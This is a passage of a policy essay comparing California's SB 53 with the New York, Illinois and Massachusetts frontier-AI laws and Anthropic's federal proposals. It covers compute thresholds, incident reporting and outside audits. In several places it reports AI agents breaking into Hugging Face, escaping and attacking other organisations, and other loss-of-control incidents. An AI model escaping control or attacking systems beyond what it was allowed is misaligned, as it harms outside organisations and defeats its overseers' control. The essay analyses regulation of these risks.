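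Calvin found OpenAI's line about supporting SB 53 "a little funny", given its conduct in 2025, but he welcomed the specific request. He wrote that the idea that a model could be dangerous before release was still new to policymakers, and that it helped to hear it from OpenAI. That seems the fairest judgement, because OpenAI can have a poor record on the law and still be right about a gap in it, particularly one that its own accident exposed.

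The Legislature, whose session was in its last days when OpenAI published the request, did not close the gap. In September Newsom signed two bills on outside verifiers and AI auditors, but the definition of a critical safety incident stayed the same. On 18 September, in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he told state agencies to recommend ways to update the definition to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. This implies he thought the existing text did not already cover them.

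The agencies' recommendations came out on 18 November. Newsom's office said in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) that they include wider incident reporting and tested procedures for shutting models down. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues similarly concluded that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Newsom had floated a special legislative session in September, but the work now passes to his successor. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

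### A lawsuit under older laws

In August, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in response to the break-in, and at the end of September his office served a subpoena on OpenAI. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) also mentions broader monitoring of the AI industry's compliance with California law.

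California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a lawsuit against OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly building and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations. In the complaint, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

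The complaint's first page lists claims for unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. The state had good reason to choose them, since the complaint seeks an injunction and abatement (an order to remove the nuisance) as well as civil penalties, and SB 53 provides only for fines. It was also doubtful that SB 53's incident rule applied. A nuisance claim doesn't require the state to show that anyone died.

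A breach of SB 53 could still support a claim in the case, because California's unfair competition statute allows suits over business practices that other laws forbid. The state alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight. This allegation is close to SB 53's subject matter, but to use the law's ban on false statements, the state would have to connect those assurances to risks on the scale the law defines.

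No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026, which is weak evidence about whether companies are obeying the law. The Attorney General's office made its investigation of the break-in public but would not say whether it had opened one over GPT-5.3-Codex. Incident reports are confidential, and few companies are large enough to face a fine. The anonymised yearly reports that the Office of Emergency Services must produce from 2027 may add little. With so few developers, even a short description of an unusual incident could identify the company, so the office may have to leave out the most useful details.

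### Claude models below the compute threshold

All these duties depend on a model counting as a frontier model, which means it took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than that, including some that had advanced the frontier of what AI could do. He also wrote that public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models had typically been too high.

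SB 53's compute threshold covers later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the first training run, according to the statute's text in AGORA. If Kaplan's figures include all such training, SB 53's duties for frontier models don't apply to most of the Claude models released this year. If they cover only the first run, some of those models may qualify as frontier models.

The total can also build up across several releases. Suppose a developer releases a model after using 5 × 10^25 operations for a first training run and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. It then trains the same model further for a second release and a third, using another 2 × 10^25 operations each time. The totals for the three releases are 7 × 10^25, 9 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26, so only the third is a frontier model, although it may be only slightly more capable than the second. If the developer instead builds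 the third release from scratch with a more efficient method, the count starts again from zero.

The Act is less clear about a model that learns from another model. A developer could train a very large model with 2 × 10^26 operations, keep it inside the company and use its output to train a smaller one with 4 × 10^25. The larger model would be a frontier model, and the developer would have to send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from its internal use. The smaller model, which customers would use, would probably not be a frontier model, because the Act's wording covers work on "a preceding foundation model" and the smaller model is new.

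Anthropic is still a large frontier developer, because the term covers any company with enough revenue that has ever trained a frontier model. But most of the duties apply to particular models.

| Duty under SB 53 | Does it apply to a Claude model below 10^26 operations? |
|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report at release | No |
| Cover the model in the legal framework | No, though Anthropic can choose to |
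| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | No, but the Act encourages it |
| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | Mostly not, because the Act defines that risk by reference to frontier models |
| Protect safety staff who report dangers | Yes |

The last row shows a drafting oddity that helps employees. The whistleblower rules are in the Labor Code and have their own definitions, which refer to foundation models of any size. An Anthropic safety employee who reports a catastrophic danger from a smaller Claude model is therefore protected, even though the company wouldn't have to report an accident with the same model.

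If Anthropic extends its legal framework to models below the compute threshold, its promises about them may become enforceable, since the law penalises a developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework". A developer could reply that the Act defines such a framework by reference to catastrophic risks, which only frontier models can pose under its definitions, and a court would have to decide. Without such an extension, Anthropic's system cards for smaller models are as voluntary as they were in 2023. Little may change for readers, because the company publishes a card with each model anyway. But when Anthropic endorsed the bill, it argued that a law would prevent companies from cutting back on such practices under competitive pressure, and SB 53 doesn't do that for smaller models.

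Anthropic warned in its endorsement that some powerful models might fall below the threshold, and it later proposed one ten times lower for federal law. Its own models now appear to be examples of the problem. Lowering the threshold would help, but perhaps not for long. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that once needed 10^26 operations would need about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later, so the same abilities would fall below a threshold of 10^25 after roughly two years. Kaplan's judgement that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities suggests that this problem is more than theoretical.

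Kaplan's remark about public estimates also matters for enforcement, because SB 53 doesn't require a developer to publish how much computing power a model took or say whether it counts as a frontier model. A reader of a Claude system card can't tell whether the law required it. If outsiders have been overestimating computing power, they may have assumed protections that didn't exist. The Attorney General could demand the figures in an investigation, but would need a reason to open one.

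By 1 January 2027 the Department of Technology must advise the Legislature on whether the Act's main definitions, those of a frontier model and of the two tiers of developer, need changing. The Department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. A test based on computing power does well on the first two criteria, because a developer plans its training budget in advance, but outsiders have difficulty verifying it. A test based on what a model can do is easier for outsiders to verify, because they can try a released model themselves, but nobody knows a model's abilities for certain until the developer has trained it.

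One compromise would be to presume that the law covers any model above a lower computing threshold, and any new model that matches the developer's existing frontier models on agreed tests. Developers could still plan ahead, and a training method that uses less compute would no longer exempt a model. But someone would have to choose the tests and keep them current. Only the Legislature can make this change.

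Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also want California to get the choice of which companies the law covers right at the start. They describe SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma between acting early, which risks locking in bad rules, and waiting, which risks serious harm. The law is supposed to produce evidence that makes later rules better. A threshold that misses some of the most capable models weakens that case, because the state would be collecting evidence about the wrong set of models.

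Anthropic has a direct interest in how California answers, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the Working Group behind SB 53 and co-wrote the Carnegie report, now works there. The report discloses the move and states that he completed the work while at Carnegie, so there is no sign that Anthropic influenced it. Dean Ball, a member of the report's advisory group, has joined OpenAI. Michael Chen, another co-author of the report, now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

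## Other states' laws and the move towards outside evaluation

Under SB 53 a developer writes its own safety rules, and usually nobody outside the company knows whether it has followed them. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws with largely the same wording, and Illinois also requires an outside auditor. The Massachusetts Senate has voted for a system in which outside evaluators would judge the models themselves.

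In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, writes that the three enacted laws all require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. He considers mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. The New York bill (New York State Senate, 2026) and the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) both include these requirements, but the three laws differ on deadlines, audits and fines.

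| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Who has the full duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue above $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California |
| Framework duty | Publish and comply with a framework describing how the company "approaches" ten matters | Publish and comply with a framework describing "in detail" how the company "handles" the same ten | The same as California |
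| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million for the first, $3 million for later ones | The same as New York |

### New York adopts California's text

New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53, and the original version was much stricter. It would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation praised it for requiring "reasonable safety protocols", a standard SB 53 lacks, because a court could have found a company's protocols inadequate even if the company had followed them exactly.

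Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, only after legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". She signed the replacement bill on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

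The replacement drops both the ban and the requirement that protocols be reasonable. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the new version also adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original size. A first violation can cost a developer at most $1 million, down from $10 million, and each later one $3 million, down from $30 million. Some comparisons of the two states, such as Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, predate the change and give the old coverage test of more than $100 million in computing costs.

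Hochul's concern about specificity was fair, since nobody has settled what reasonable protocols for a frontier model would be. But courts routinely apply standards of reasonableness. The text she preferred is no more specific about safety, because it leaves the specifics to developers and lets them provide very few.

New York improved on California's text in some ways. It requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a company handles each risk, which should make it harder to rely on phrases like "as appropriate". The law doesn't define "in detail", but a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the law and can consider requiring further reports. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable power. In 2025 Anthropic had listed the lack of a way for regulators to update the rules among its reservations about SB 53.

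Large developers must also register with the New York office, name their major owners and share the cost of running the office. This should give New York staff whose main job is this law, whereas enforcement in California depends on an attorney general with many other priorities. The office will publish a list of registered companies, so the public will know which ones consider themselves large frontier developers, but not which of their models passed the computing threshold.

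New York's law is weaker than California's on whistleblowers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final version has no protections for them, although earlier drafts had some.

A developer that wants one framework for the whole country will have to write it to New York's standard and report incidents within 72 hours wherever they happen. But all three states use the same four kinds of critical safety incident and the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so their laws share the same gaps. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt, would have raised the same doubts in New York and Illinois as in California, and a shorter deadline doesn't help if no report is due. Claude models below the threshold fall outside all three laws. New York's office might be able to ask for reports on near misses, but it probably can't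 rewrite the definitions.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in early July 2026. The annual audits begin on 1 January 2028, two years earlier than the audits that California legislators added to SB 53 and then removed in August 2025.

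The auditor checks whether a large developer has substantially complied with the section of the law that covers frameworks, transparency reports, false statements and summaries of internal risks. The audit report must describe any material deviation, explain it and suggest improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report and a summary within 30 days of receiving it.

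The auditor has a right to see unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the law, though the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a move "from transparency to verification". The description is accurate for promises an outsider can check. If a company skipped outside testing it had promised, California might learn of it only from an employee, while in Illinois the auditor would ask for the test results and find none.

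If a company promised only "safeguards appropriate to the level of risk", an auditor would have little to check. Americans for Responsible Innovation had expected that, without outside verification, California would enforce SB 53 only in "fairly egregious cases". Illinois deals with that problem by requiring audits, but it still doesn't require a company's commitments to be sufficient. It also leaves out a useful requirement from California's abandoned version, that the auditor identify passages too unclear to audit.

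The Illinois audit has other limits. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section of the law, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether a company hid one. The Attorney General receives a report that the developer has redacted. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, which gives firms that want repeat business a reason to be lenient. Even so, a signed report by a named auditor would be much better evidence for a prosecutor than anything SB 53 produces, and a company that knows an auditor is coming will probably keep better records.

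From 2028, a company that breaks one promise in a framework it uses nationwide could be violating three states' laws at once. If all three states sued, the maximum fines would total $3 million for a first violation and $7 million for a later one ($1 million in California and $3 million in each of the other two states). For a company with revenue just above the threshold, $7 million is 1.4% of a year's revenue, compared with 0.2% under SB 53 alone. A $7 million fine is still small for a company with billions in revenue.

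The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the three laws as a set that appears intentional, with California covering transparency, New York adding an oversight office and Illinois adding audits. New York, at least, deliberately matched its law to California's through Hochul's amendment, which aimed to bring the RAISE Act into line with SB 53.

OpenAI endorsed the shared model as a de facto national standard and called the process "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A year after asking California for an exemption, the company was recommending a state law with mandatory audits, which suggests that audits were less of a burden than their removal from SB 53 might have implied. OpenAI may also have been influenced by what Massachusetts was considering.

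### Massachusetts and the evaluation of models

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill that would require leading developers to undergo independent reviews of the catastrophic risks from their models at least once every 120 days. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reports that the findings would be public but that the state could not use them to halt development. The bill also includes an annual compliance review like the one in Illinois, but in the 120-day reviews evaluators would assess a model's dangers independently of the developer's guidelines. They would look for risks on roughly SB 53's scale, meaning at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage.

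Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", which put it at odds with Google and OpenAI, The Information reported. OpenAI argued that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect against the dangers legislators feared, and it wanted states to follow Illinois instead. Inconsistency between states "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion", said Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work.

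The argument about delay is weaker than it sounds. As Ryan describes the bill, the reviews would follow a fixed schedule, and the state couldn't stop a model because of a review. The reviews would take up staff time, and a company might choose to hold back a model after a bad one, but that delay is arguably the point of having reviews.

Fowler compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection that checks the brake lights and windscreen wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it every few months. The comparison conveys the difference in effort, but it makes the Illinois audit sound stricter than it is, because Illinois auditors check developers against standards the developers wrote themselves rather than standards set by the state.

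A better objection is that nobody is very good at this kind of evaluation yet. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that experts disagree about the key risks and how they might arise. Most of these problems affect evaluators who have to judge how dangerous a model is, rather than auditors who only check whether a promised test took place. Three reviews a year also leave evaluators little time for the slow studies that might settle the question. Even such studies can be inconclusive, as Anthropic's own laboratory trial of biological risk was.

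But the developer faces the same uncertainty, and it also has a product to sell. Even without a reliable test, an outside evaluator can point out that a company's evidence doesn't support its conclusion. That is probably the most useful thing an outsider could do now.

The proposal may not survive the year. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that the House passed its version of the bill 148–2 on 8 July with no provisions on frontier AI. On 30 July the two chambers appointed six negotiators to settle the differences, including Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions. Massachusetts legislators used to finish formal business by 31 July, but new rules let them vote later on bills that come out of such talks, according to Healy (2026), in *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*.

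The bill was still stalled on 3 December. The House's chief negotiator said legislators might not finish all 12 of the bills under negotiation, while his Senate counterpart was optimistic. If the chambers don't agree by the end of the session on 5 January 2027, the bill will lapse. The reason for the delay isn't public, and the bill deals with much besides AI, so a failure wouldn't necessarily mean legislators had rejected outside evaluation. The governor, who must also agree, left the AI provisions out of her original proposal.

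### Anthropic's change of position

Anthropic had changed its position by the time it praised the Massachusetts bill. In 2025 it asked for disclosure, which it called an interim step. Its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026 is a set of proposals for legislators, mainly federal ones, and not a safety framework for its own models. In it, Anthropic wrote that transparency gives governments, evaluators and the public a record of how a developer manages risk, but that transparency alone "is not sufficient for advanced AI".

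The company gave three main reasons. It thought frontier models could plausibly enable severe and hard-to-reverse harm in the near term, from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or automated research. It wrote that "self-assessment is not enough". It also argued that disclosure and evaluation help people see which models are safe but need "real enforcement" behind them, eventually including a way to block or deter the release of a dangerous model.

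Anthropic stated the second reason without arguing for it, but Holden Karnofsky had made a good argument for it in February. He wrote that the prospect of a costly deadline was distorting the company's judgement of its own risks. If that can happen at the company with the longest record of publishing risk assessments, it can presumably happen at the others.

Under the proposal, a developer would have to engage at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report and system cards, have access to its most capable models and be able to question its staff. It would then publish a review, stating whether it disagreed with the developer about the level of risk. This arrangement is closer to the Massachusetts bill than to the Illinois audit.

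Anthropic acknowledged that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". It also worried that companies would choose the most lenient evaluators. It suggested that government agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, a protection Illinois does not have.

The June proposal also includes several provisions that SB 53 lacks. It would give contractors whistleblower protection, require developers to report the theft of model weights even if nobody was hurt, and make fines grow with a company's worldwide revenue. It would also cover a company with little revenue if it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and built models above the computing threshold, which Anthropic set at 10^25 operations.

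Anthropic listed options on blocking models but did not choose one. An agency might fine a developer, ban further releases until the developer fixed a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. These powers come close to those SB 1047 would have given California, though Anthropic listed ways to limit them, such as requiring the agency to go to court or to rely on the findings of the developer or its evaluator.

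But Anthropic kept the weakest part of SB 53's incident rule, under which a developer reports a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It also kept the 15-day deadline, although New York had already chosen 72 hours. A month later, agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic escaped and attacked other organisations, and Anthropic's wording would not clearly have required either company to report it.

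The proposal protects state laws more than Anthropic's 2025 complaint about a "patchwork" of them might have suggested. Under the proposal, Congress should override state laws only if the federal rules are at least as strong as the proposal's strongest measures. Even then, federal law should displace state law only on the specific functions Congress has taken over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk, and should not affect people's right to sue under state law. Without a strong federal law, states "should retain full authority to legislate".

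Anthropic's condition for a federal law is based on its own proposals rather than on enacted state laws, so a federal law that met it could displace a stricter state rule. For example, a state requirement for reviews every 120 days could give way to a federal rule that called for them less often. Illinois lets a developer satisfy its whole law by following a federal one, but only if the federal law requires outside audits and is substantially equivalent or stricter. California and New York accept a federal substitute only for incident reporting.

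*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. The draft would have overridden state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including those in SB 53, but left child-safety and civil-rights laws in place. According to Hashim, advocates objected that it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a dangerous model and would leave Congress as the only route to stronger rules. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.
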